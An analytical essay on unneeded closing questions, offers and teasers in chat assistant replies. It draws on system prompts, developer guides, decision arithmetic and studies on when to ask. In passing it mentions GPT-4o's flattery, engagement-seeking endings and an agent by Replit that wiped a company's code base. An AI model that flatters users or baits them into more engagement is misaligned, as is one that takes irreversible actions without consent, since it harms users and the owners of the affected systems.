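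OpenAI has confirmed that a system prompt contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Willison quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the system message used at launch had "unintended behavior effects". But OpenAI also traced the flattery partly to changes in training. Closing questions could likewise come from both system prompts and training.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its own apps, so their authorship is certain. The documentation is available in several languages, but the prompts are in English. The table compares Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

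| Rule | Fable 5, 9 June | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid more than one question per reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Try to address an ambiguous request before asking about it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't try to get another message from a user who is ready to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the section on wellbeing: don't encourage the user to keep talking | Yes | No | No |

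The June prompt also tells Claude to avoid repeating that it is willing to continue the conversation. That rule covers "Let me know if you need anything else" fairly directly.

Other instructions could add closing questions or invitations. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks for "specific and relevant questions" and "genuine curiosity", nearly the same wording as reported for o3. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows Claude to spread an answer over several turns and to mention that it has more to add. If Claude mentions this without saying what it left out, the ending is close to a teaser.

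All three prompts require a particular ending when someone asks about suicide for research or information. Claude should close by noting that the topic is sensitive and that it can offer to help find support if the person is affected. A program counting offers would include these endings, though they come from an instruction and may be important to the user.

Examples in a prompt can also affect how replies end. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply to a request to copy the cover of a well-known picture book. In it, the model declines, offers to create an original cover or discuss the design, and ends by asking what title the user would want. Lin and colleagues found that the base models they tested copied closing lines from examples in their prompts, so this sample reply might encourage closing questions even without a rule requiring them.

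In another example in the same prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and the sample reply ends without a question. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, ran a small accidental test of this example by sending Fable 5.1 the same request. The model repeated the sample reply almost word for word, drew the banner, and then offered to add the boy's name or age or change the colors.

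The sample reply can't have been the source of that offer. The offer may have come from training, but the model's prompt also contained the book-cover example and other instructions that Anthropic has not published. This is also only one reply, and the offer wasn't obviously unnecessary, since many parents would want the child's name on the banner.

A model may keep a habit after the rule against it is removed from the prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that Anthropic had removed a ban on words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. By September the ban was in the Fable 5.1 prompt.

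The same comparison shows that the Opus 4.7 prompt has a new rule: when minor details are missing, users typically want an attempt "now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask before starting only if it can't answer the request without the missing information, and it should try to find that information with a tool before asking. Under this rule, the Oslo traveler would get a list without being asked anything first, perhaps after Claude had checked a calendar for the dates.

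Anthropic also publishes older versions of its prompts, so a researcher could run Fable 5.1 through the API with the June prompt and again with the September prompt. If invitations were more common with the September prompt, restoring the dropped rules one at a time would show which of them mattered. The app's current instructions wouldn't interfere, since Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that changes to the app prompts don't affect the API. However, the experiment wouldn't fully reproduce the app, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions.

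### The text circulated as GPT-5's prompt

In August 2025, a text said to be GPT-5's system prompt appeared on GitHub, then on Reddit a day later. The copy in *GPT-5 System Prompt* is dated 7 August, the day OpenAI published the model's system card. It contains the line "Do not end with opt-in questions or hedging closers."

*Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025) lists seven forbidden phrases, including "want me to do that", "if you want, I can" and "should I". The first is "Would you like me to", which the reported Gemini prompt recommends. The alleged GPT-5 prompt allows at most one necessary clarifying question, "at the start, not at the end", and tells the model to take any obvious next step itself. A model following these rules could ask the Oslo traveler about the season before writing the list, but couldn't finish by offering a second list for the children.

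Users on Hacker News questioned whether anyone could reproduce the text and suggested it might be a decoy. OpenAI has not confirmed that the text is authentic.

Çıtak also points out that OpenAI described GPT-5 as a routed system, which fits poorly with a single prompt for everything. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with smaller versions taking over once users reached their limits. The text could still be genuine, since each model could have had its own prompt, but it might have applied to only some replies.

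*ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, a version posted by Zei33 and dated 27 September 2025, has some of the same opening lines but no ban on closing questions before the section on tools. OpenAI may have removed the ban by then, or used different prompts for different models or accounts. One or both texts may also be wrong.

If the August text was genuine, it suggests that GPT-5 tended to end replies with offers before the prompt was added, because a developer has little reason to forbid seven phrases that a model rarely uses. The rule could also have been left over from an earlier model. OpenAI's later developer guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, warns against carrying over every instruction from old prompts, because they often contain guidance that newer models no longer need.

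If a model kept ending replies with phrases its instructions ban, that would be further evidence of a trained habit, because something other than the instructions would have to be making those phrases likely, and training is the obvious candidate. TechRadar's writer kept getting "Want me to", and OpenAI's sample replies from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant close with "If you want, I can also". Both resemble phrases on the banned list.

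This is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model that wrote those replies had the ban in its prompt. The sample replies are from later models, which may have had different instructions.

The rest of the August text could also have contributed to the endings the prompt forbids. It describes an "encouraging assistant" that fosters "intellectual curiosity", and a model might well express both in a closing question.

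There is also no baseline for how often replies would include offers without the ban. If the ban cut offers from 80% of replies to 20% (invented figures), it would have removed three-quarters of them, but many users would still see one every day and conclude that the instruction had failed.

A developer can test the ban without knowing whether the leaked text is genuine. As long as OpenAI offers GPT-5 through the API, the developer can put the same sentence into a system prompt and compare how replies end with and without it.

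### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule is a guideline, the kind that developers and users can override most easily, so developers can use an app's prompt to request more or fewer questions.

The early "interactive" setting addressed padding, but OpenAI has since retired most of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance. The company's developer guides now give more specific advice about how to end replies.

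Anthropic's constitution, its public description of the character it wants Claude to have, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. The June prompt for Fable 5 repeated the point about engagement. Anthropic may have left it out in September because it thought training already covered it.

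OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide describes the model's default style as direct and free of "unnecessary conversational padding". Under one sample prompt, the model should ask a question only if a missing detail could make a real difference to its reply or if guessing would be risky, and it should keep the question narrow. It should stop once the user has enough context to understand and trust the answer. Another sample prompt, for a more expressive assistant, encourages questions when the problem is "blurry".

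*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for its current models, acknowledges that they tend to make offers. It says GPT-6.2 Astra "may propose a next step and wait for confirmation" when the user's intent is unclear.

Suppose a user writes "I'm going to Oslo for three days in January and never know what to pack." The model could offer to write a packing list, or it could just write one. If the user wanted a list, the offer makes them send another message to get it. But if they wanted something else, such as advice on choosing a suitcase, the offer saves them from reading the wrong answer.

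OpenAI suggests that developers who would rather have the list instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and not "offer to do the work" unless it has no way to proceed. Under another sample instruction, if the final response would be a suggested next step, the model should take that step itself, provided the step is authorized and within the task. The model should still stop to ask if it is blocked, the scope changes significantly, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible.

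These instructions mainly cover unfinished work. They don't cover the case where the model has completed a packing list and might offer a second one for the children. Writing the second list unasked could go beyond the task, so a developer who wants the reply to end after the first list needs a separate instruction.

The guide is fairly good evidence that part of the tendency is in the model. It is for developers who write their own system prompts, and OpenAI says its examples address behavior it has seen in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. If ChatGPT's prompt were the only cause, these developers would have little need for the advice. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the models do this or what caused it, and the guide is about requests with unclear intent, while unnecessary closing questions and invitations also follow clear requests.

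### Users' attempts to turn the endings off

TechRadar's writer made three attempts to stop the closing offers. He first turned off a setting called "Show follow up suggestions in chats", but when he went back to his conversation, he still got offers beginning "Want me to". He concluded that the setting must control something else. It may control suggestions that the app displays separately from the reply, in which case turning it off wouldn't change what the model writes.

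He then typed "Do not ask follow-up questions" into the box for ChatGPT's traits, which also had no effect. The offers stopped after he entered "You should never end a response by asking a question" and started a new chat.

The successful instruction may have worked because of its wording. A model could treat "Want me to put that in a table?" as an offer and not a follow-up question, but it is clear whether the last sentence of a reply is a question. Taken literally, however, the instruction still allows "Let me know if you want a table" and forbids ending a reply with a useful clarifying question.

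The new chat may also have mattered, since he mentions starting one only for the last attempt. If he made the second attempt in the old conversation, the model still had its earlier replies in context, each ending in an offer, and might have continued the pattern. Trying both instructions in new chats would show whether the wording was responsible.

A few replies also aren't enough to show that an instruction has eliminated the endings. If the instruction had reduced offers to 10% of replies, five new chats with one reply each would contain no offers about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it had done nothing and offers still ended half of all replies, this would happen only about 3% of the time. A short trial can therefore show that an instruction has some effect, but it takes about 30 replies without an offer to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 10%.

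## When is a question worth asking?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve the reply enough to justify the inconvenience to the user. For the Oslo packing list, that depends on how confidently the model can predict the season, how bad a wrong list would be and how much effort it takes to answer. Offers need a separate comparison because a "yes" leads to extra work rather than a better version of what the user requested. Some questions, such as a request for permission to spend money, are worth asking even when the model can predict the answer.

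### The season question in numbers

The value of information compares the best reply the model can give now with the best it could give, on average, after hearing the answer:

value of information = expected value of the best reply after the answer − expected value of the best reply now

The model should ask a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it and the added wait for the finished reply.

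Suppose the traveler gives no dates, and the model puts the chance of a winter trip at 0.8. A list that matches the season is worth 1 and a list for the wrong season is worth 0.3. These values, like all the Oslo figures in this section, are only illustrative. If the model writes a winter list straight away, the expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86

A summer list would be worth only 0.44, so the winter list is the better guess. If the model asks first, it can write a list that matches the answer, which is worth 1. The value of information is the gain over the winter list, 0.14. If asking subtracts 0.10, the question is worth asking, but only by 0.04.

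Small changes to the situation reverse this result:

| Situation | Best reply without asking | Value of information | Ask at a cost of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winter is 0.8 | Winter list, 0.86 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Chance of winter is 0.95 | Winter list, 0.965 | 0.035 | No |
| Chance of winter is 0.8, and a list for both seasons is worth 0.95 | List for both seasons, 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| Chance of winter is 0.8, but a wrong list is still worth 0.9 | Winter list, 0.98 | 0.02 | No |
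| Chance of winter is 0.8, but 30% of travelers haven't chosen a date | Winter list, 0.86 | 0.098 | No, narrowly |

If the traveler mentioned skis, the chance of winter might rise to 0.95. With the original values, the model should stop asking once that chance passes about 0.86.

A list that covers both seasons removes the need to ask about the dates, even though they remain just as uncertain. The list is worth 0.95 rather than 1 because the traveler has to skip a few lines, so the traveler's answer could add at most 0.05.

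In the fourth row, the model is exactly as unsure as in the first, but a mistake matters less. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would make the model ask in both cases.

If answering took no time or effort, asking a question could never lower the expected value of the reply, because the model could ignore the answer and write the reply it would have written anyway. But an answer can improve the reply only by changing it, so a conversational question such as "What are you most looking forward to?" needs some other justification.

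### Do the extra work, offer it or stop

After finishing the list, the model could write a second one for the children, offer to write it, or end the reply. Let q be the chance that the user wants the children's list. Suppose it is worth 1 to a user who wants it, and reading it costs 0.2. Accepting an offer costs a further turn, at 0.15, and reading the offer itself costs 0.02. The expected values are

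do it: q − 0.2

offer it: q × (1 − 0.2 − 0.15) − 0.02 = 0.65q − 0.02

stop: 0

If the model writes the second list unasked, every user has to read or skip it, including those without children. If it offers to write the list instead, only the users who accept need to read it and take an extra turn.

| Chance that the user wants it | Do it | Offer it | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Do it |
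| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.045 | 0 | Offer it |
| 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.007 | 0 | Stop |

A user who wrote "we're taking the kids" probably belongs in the first row, and one who mentioned a business conference probably belongs in the last. With these values, stopping is best when the chance is below about 0.03, and doing the work is best when it is above about 0.51.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that decide for themselves when to help, proves a general version of this result. If the expected value of each option is a straight line in the probability that the user needs help, the best option can change only where two lines cross. Some options may not be best at any probability. In the example, offering is never the best choice if having to read the offer lowers its value by more than 0.13. That might happen in a voice conversation, where the user can't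 skim the offer.

A parent who wants the children's list can type "and one for the kids" without being offered it, but the table gives stopping a value of zero, as if no one would. It therefore overstates the advantage of offers. If 80% of the users who want the list would ask for it anyway, stopping is worth 0.8 × 0.65q = 0.52q, and an offer is better only when q is above about 0.15. At q = 0.1, stopping is now the better choice, with a value of 0.052 compared with 0.045 for an offer. Offers are therefore most useful for things the user wouldn't think to request or doesn't know the model can do.

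The same arithmetic rules out teasers, such as a hint that there is one item most visitors forget. Reading the hint takes about as long as reading the item itself, perhaps 0.02 for either. Naming the item is worth q − 0.02, while hinting at it is worth q × (1 − 0.02 − 0.15) − 0.02, which is lower for any q above zero. The model should name the item if it is likely enough to be useful, and otherwise leave it out.

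A developer could estimate q from the share of offers that users accept, but those figures come only from replies that contained an offer. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that stays silent gets no data on whether its help was needed. They also advise against using acceptance as a goal in itself, because that would favor offers that are easy to accept.

### Can a model estimate what an answer is worth?

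Real requests don't include the probability of each thing the user might want, so *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model estimate it. For every candidate question, the model predicts how likely each answer is, then re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The program calculates how much better the final choice would be on average and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero. The method allows only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, to keep the number of possible answers small.

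The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a person would choose, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal 1. With the same penalty per question, the method allowed more questions in the medical task than in the animal task, continuing for several questions after a confidence-based rule stopped.

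The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model reported a certain level of confidence. These are Gemini's results on the animal and medical tasks combined, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
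| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for the alternatives and compared their own method, which had no setting to tune, with whichever did best at each cost. This favored the alternatives, because their settings were chosen after the results were known. Across all tasks and both models, the method still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

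But the method lost in the two cases most like an unneeded closing question, where the penalty for asking is high relative to the value of the answer. With the penalty set at 0.20, it would have done better by never asking anything, perhaps because the models overestimated what they would learn. Their probabilities were fairly accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where ten times as much was at stake. This explanation is a guess, since Dong and colleagues don't trace the losses to overestimation.

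The researchers also chose the penalty for each question themselves, and made it the same for the tenth question as for the first, though the annoyance of Chorus users suggests that each further question bothers people more. According to Dong and colleagues, measuring the effort it takes to answer a question is an open research problem. Until someone measures it for ordinary chats, a developer can use the rule to compare questions, but can't be very confident that a particular one is worth asking.

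### Answering first and being corrected

In a chat, the user can correct a reply without being asked anything. Suppose the model writes the winter list, and a July traveler replies "it's in summer". If that correction costs 0.15, because the traveler first had to read an unsuitable list, the expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.97

Asking first was worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Answering first is better here because four travelers in five never have to do anything.

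*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask a question or reply immediately. The model generates several guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates asking a question and getting an answer, as well as replying immediately and having the user accept or correct the reply. REVOIR picks the option with the higher net expected value.

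In one test, another language model played a user asking ambiguous factual questions. When this simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method in that comparison, which used the small Llama-3.1-8B model, asked more questions and needed more exchanges overall.

The second test used cooking tasks for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The person couldn't correct the result, so asking was the only way to learn those preferences.

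| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56–59% | About a fifth as many as the fine-tuned model |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | About one eleventh as many as always asking |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% | – |

A model that always asked did about as well as REVOIR without examples, and about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR with examples. The gap in the number of questions is less impressive than it looks, because the other methods didn't account for the burden of asking and so had no reason to ask fewer. The gap in preferences satisfied is harder to dismiss, because those methods could ask at any point while cooking, while REVOIR had to ask everything before it started.

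Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at deciding when to ask. In the factual test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked for very little clarification and apparently used the extra reasoning to work on its answer, but its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly.

All of these users were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which reasonably supports that part of the test. But a real traveler might not notice that a list is unsuitable, or might give up without saying so. In the Oslo example, if a July traveler never corrects the list, the list's expected value falls back to 0.86, and asking first is better again.

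A clarifying question at the end of a reply should be compared with stating the assumption, because the model has already given its answer. Suppose the winter list ends with "Is the trip in winter?" A July traveler will notice the mistake, but they would also notice it if the list began with "For a winter trip:". The other four travelers already have what they need, and the heading leaves them no question to answer. A closing question of this kind is therefore usually no better than stating the assumption, unless users tend to overlook the statement.

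### When the answer comes too late

Answering first works for a packing list because the model can rewrite it in seconds. It works badly if the model spends an hour building a report for calendar quarters and the user meant fiscal quarters.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly an answer loses its value during long tasks. The researchers gave models 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The models couldn't ask for it, so the results reflect only when it arrived. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

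These are the results on one of three sets of tasks, MCP-Atlas, in which models use software tools:

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was gone. Information about the data had a smaller maximum benefit, which fell more gradually, perhaps because the models could find some of that information by exploring.

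The other two sets of tasks don't support the general claim in the paper's summary that information arriving after the midpoint leaves a model worse off than if it had never asked. In the software repair tasks, information about the goal still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 when it arrived at 90%, and the other three kinds of information also helped that late. Models solved so few of the office tasks, even with complete instructions, that timing made no clear difference. The samples are also small, with 18 combinations of task and model in the goal row above.

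When models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. In the tool tasks, that would have been too late to get most of the benefit of knowing the goal. But these models were doing the office tasks, where the researchers found little effect of timing, so it is unclear how much the delay hurt their results.

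### Looking it up before asking

A model can sometimes find the answer without asking the user. The traveler may have given the dates twenty messages earlier, or the model may have access to their calendar. Searching takes time and computation and can fail, so the model should weigh it the same way it weighs asking.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out this comparison for several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent is missing one piece of information. At every step it can search for that information, submit a question, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The paper assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to the time the person spends answering, and to each period a task remains unfinished.

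Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. An agent with a pending question should therefore keep searching only while

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting for it) > cost of a search

In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has only about a 2% chance, and the agent should stop searching and wait.

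More surprisingly, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one with nothing else to do. An idle agent would waste time waiting for an answer, so it should try a quick search first. If it has useful work left, it can ask immediately and do that work while it waits. In another of the paper's examples, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the agent acts optimally in both cases. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether an agent is wasting people's attention.

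With several agents, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates this delay for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its penalty was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. The penalty was 18% lower than from always asking about the most important task first, 31% lower than from asking in random order, and 29% lower than from having an agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

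GPT-6.1 Sol also carried out purchasing tasks under the same policies, with a scripted person answering its questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the new policy cost an average of 11.2% less than a version that ignored the delay to other tasks. That average covers only ten cases, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the new policy cost exactly the same as always asking.

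These models assume that every answer is correct and that an agent can never go ahead on a guess. A chat model can guess, and for a packing list it usually should, so the results are more relevant to a model that is about to buy something or run a long job. The idea of working while waiting also applies to the packing list. A model that needs the travel dates can ask for them and still list the passport, plug adapter and toiletries, which the traveler needs in any season.

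### Questions that do more than collect information

By the value of information alone, every conversational question fails, and so do some questions that people would insist on. Being asked can matter in itself, so a fuller rule is

ask if direct effect of being asked + value of information > cost of asking

Tang and colleagues include such a direct effect in their formula and give politeness, commitment and relationships as examples. But almost any ritual ending could pass this test if someone claims a large enough direct effect, so each purpose needs its own argument.

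**Consent.** Suppose the model can order winter boots from a shop that doesn't accept returns, and it estimates a 97% chance that the traveler wants them. A wanted pair is worth 1 and an unwanted pair −1, so ordering now has an expected value of 0.94. Asking first would raise this to 0.97, but the gain of 0.03 is less than the 0.10 penalty for asking. By the simple rule, the model should spend the traveler's money without asking.

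Raising the penalty for a mistake would fix this example, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. Tang and colleagues instead treat permission as a limit on what the system may do. Without permission, the system can ask for it but can't place the order, however high the order's expected value. The model's belief that the traveler would agree isn't enough, and only an actual "yes" allows the order. As an example of what can go wrong with irreversible acts, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe an agent made by the software company Replit that wiped a company's code base.

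This argument justifies fewer questions than it might seem to. Tang and colleagues' record of permissions covers what the user has agreed to, for what purpose and until when, so asking again within those limits adds nothing. A model also doesn't need consent to write more text in a chat, which is all GPT-4o was asking for when it told a user to type "Yes, I'd like to continue".

In teaching, a question can be worth asking even when the asker knows the answer. When a tutor asks "What happens to the sign when you move this term to the other side?", the student benefits from working it out. The question also has value of information in the ordinary sense, because the reply may reveal a misunderstanding, and the tutor can then explain the step differently.

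Whether the rule gives the right result depends on what counts as the outcome. The question delays the solution without helping if only the quality of the current reply counts, but it may be the most valuable part of the reply if the outcome is what the student can do in next week's test. The choice also depends on the student, since someone who has finished the exercise and wants to check the result doesn't need a question about the first step.

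When a user needs emotional support, a closing question can help even if the answer doesn't change what the model does next. A user who writes "My father died on Tuesday" may not have a task in mind, and "Would you like to tell me about him?" gives them an opening to talk. An unwanted question can also do more harm here than after a request for a packing list, because a user who wanted to say it once and stop now has to refuse the invitation or ignore it. What the person has already written is a better guide to whether to ask than an average over all users. Three long paragraphs about the father suggest that they want to talk, and "I just need the wording for the notice" suggests that they don't.

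**Rapport** is the hardest purpose to check, though it is the easiest to claim. The experiments on live conversations support asking follow-up questions such as "How did the interview go?", but they don't show that generic invitations help. A developer who believes that "Let me know if you need anything else" builds rapport could test this by giving randomly chosen users otherwise identical replies without the line. If the developer is right, users who see the line should be more satisfied than those who don't, even after a month.

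The four 2026 studies do not show when a question is worth asking for teaching, emotional support or rapport. They measure correct answers, satisfied preferences, completed tasks and costs, none of which would reflect how a user benefits from being asked.

### “Something else” at the doctor's

A generic invitation can still be useful. The best evidence comes from family doctors, whose patients often arrive with several problems and mention only one. *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) tested the effect of adding one question to visits with 20 doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. After the patient described the first problem, half the doctors asked "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" and the other half asked the same question with "something" in place of "anything".

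Patients had listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers could tell which ones never came up. Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else" and 53% when asked about "anything else". UCLA Health's *'Some' difference in bedside manner reduces patients' unmet needs* reports that the study had 224 patients and that the "something" question reduced unmet concerns by 75%. In the comparison group, 37% of patients with several concerns left with one unmet, so the question helped perhaps a quarter of such patients. Asking it didn't make visits noticeably longer.

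The doctors' question named no symptom and would have suited any patient, yet it brought out problems that the doctors could then treat. A rule that removed every generic invitation would remove this question too.

But the result doesn't support asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The "anything" version, which is closer to that line, left about as many concerns unmet as asking no question. Heritage and colleagues chose the two words because "any" tends to go with negative sentences, as in "I don't have any pain", and may make people more likely to answer "no". A chat model that ends every reply with this question could be using the less useful wording.

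Even the advantage of "something" is uncertain. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (2018), Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, including Heritage, tried a similar comparison with 21 family doctors and 320 patients in southern England. The choice between "any" and "some" made no apparent difference to how many concerns patients raised. The trial was small, meant to prepare for a larger one, and differed from the American study in several ways. For instance, the doctors asked about "some other concerns", and many patients had booked in advance.

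Only nine of the 252 English patients who gave complete answers also ended the visit without mentioning everything they had planned to. In recordings where the doctor hadn't been trained to ask, about half the patients raised a further concern unprompted. A question can't add much if people will speak up anyway, and neither can offering a children's list when most parents would request one. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the exact words, since doctors who do ask tend to wait until the end, when little time remains.

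A chat user who forgets a question can send one more message, while a patient may need another appointment. The doctors also asked once per visit, not after every answer. The closest equivalent in a chat would be when a user writes "I have a few questions about my lease", asks only about the deposit and then thanks the model for its answer. Asking "What else did you want to know about the lease?" could then remind them of something they meant to raise.

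## How can unneeded endings be measured in transcripts?

A researcher can measure unneeded endings by labeling a random sample of a model's replies. For each reply, the labeler separates the ending from the answer, classifies the ending, judges whether the user needed it, and scores how generic its wording is. At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Before using a model to label the rest, the researcher should compare its labels with theirs. The sample must include replies that end without a question or offer, because some of them should have had one.

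No one appears to have published all of these steps for ordinary chats, but researchers have built and tested several of the parts.

### Where the answer stops

The ending starts after the last sentence that gives the user something they asked for. In the Oslo reply, that is the sentence about the plug adapter.

A program that takes the last sentence of each reply as the unneeded ending will make mistakes. If a user asks for an email to a landlord, the draft may close with "Let me know if you have any questions", which is part of the answer. If a user asks for a quiz on Norwegian verbs, the final question is part of the quiz. Whoever marks where the answer ends therefore has to read the request as well as the reply.

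Endings can also be longer than one sentence. If we kept only the last sentence of the GPT-5.3 Instant reply about archery, we would keep the offer but lose three requests for information.

Replies that consist only of a question need a separate category from full answers that end in one. The Chatbot Arena votes on closing questions were hard to interpret partly because they combined the two.

### Phrase lists and model judges

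The next step is to label the ending as a clarifying question, conversational question, offer, generic invitation or teaser. Some endings need two labels, such as the offer to show three cars without naming them. A single yes-or-no verdict, like the one Huang and colleagues get from EUDAIMONIA's judge, would not distinguish a teaser from a friendly sign-off.

The easiest way to measure unneeded endings is to search transcripts for a list of phrases. The search gives the same result every time, so it works well for checking whether one phrase became rarer after an update. But it can't distinguish the landlord email from a real invitation, and it misses any wording that isn't on the list. Tannenbaum warns that a count of zero from his own dictionaries applies only to the phrases in them.

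A model judge can read the user's request and recognize an offer in any wording, but its results depend on which model does the judging. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had chat models write the user's next message and used another model to judge whether each message was a genuine reaction to the conversation. When they switched the judge from GPT-5.4 nano to the larger GPT-5.4 mini, the share of the same 7,815 messages judged genuine fell from 26.6% to 18.5%.

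Switching judges changed some models' figures much more than others. On one set of conversations, the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 43.0% to 16.1%, while the figures for Alibaba's Qwen models stayed about the same or rose slightly. A study of closing lines could likewise rank one model above another only because of the judge it used.

Comparing the phrase list's results with the model judge's can expose errors in either. A person can read the endings where the two disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both may be wrong.

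### Four tests of need

A judge can apply four tests to decide whether the user needed an ending. Each can give the wrong answer, so recording the results separately is safer than adding them up. For the first three, the judge shouldn't see what the user wrote next, because that text wasn't available to the model when it replied.

In the **deletion test**, the judge covers the ending and considers whether the user would be worse off without it. For example, the traveler would lose nothing if the Oslo reply left out "Let me know if you need anything else."

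Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, ran a version of this test on search requests. Their dataset, ClariQ, contains requests, possible clarifying questions and people's answers. They searched with the request alone, then with a question and its answer added, and compared the results.

| Question added to the search | How often the top result was relevant |
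|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| The best one available | 42.8% |
| One chosen by a model or ranking program | 21.2–24.5% |
| The worst one available | 0% |

The right question nearly doubled the success rate, but the questions the programs chose barely helped. These were small models by today's standards, and a search engine has to use whatever text it receives, while a chat model could ignore an unhelpful answer. Still, the experiment shows why the test has to use the exact question the model asked, since an average over all possible questions would hide the difference between the best and the worst.

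The deletion test fails on teasers. Deleting "There is one item most visitors forget" removes the traveler's only sign that the list is incomplete, so the teaser seems useful. The judge should also compare the reply with one that names the item. As with a tutor's question, the result depends on which outcome is measured.

In the **answer change** test, the judge writes two or three plausible answers to the closing question, gets the model's next reply to each, and checks whether the replies differ in ways that matter to the task. A question about the season passes because "winter" and "summer" lead to different packing lists.

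This test is too easy to pass if any change in wording counts, because the wording will nearly always change. A user might answer "What are you most looking forward to?" with "the fjords" or "the museums", and a model will write something different about each while the packing list stays the same. Even the same answer can produce different replies, so repeating it several times shows how much variation to expect. The judge can then look for changes larger than that, and only in the part of the reply the user asked for.

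Offers always pass a test of whether the user's answer would change the next reply, since saying "yes" to an offer of a children's list produces the list and saying "no" doesn't. It is better to judge offers by comparing replies that do the extra work, offer it or stop.

The judge checks whether the conversation already contains the answer to the closing question. For example, if a traveler has written "10 to 12 January", the model doesn't need to ask about the season.

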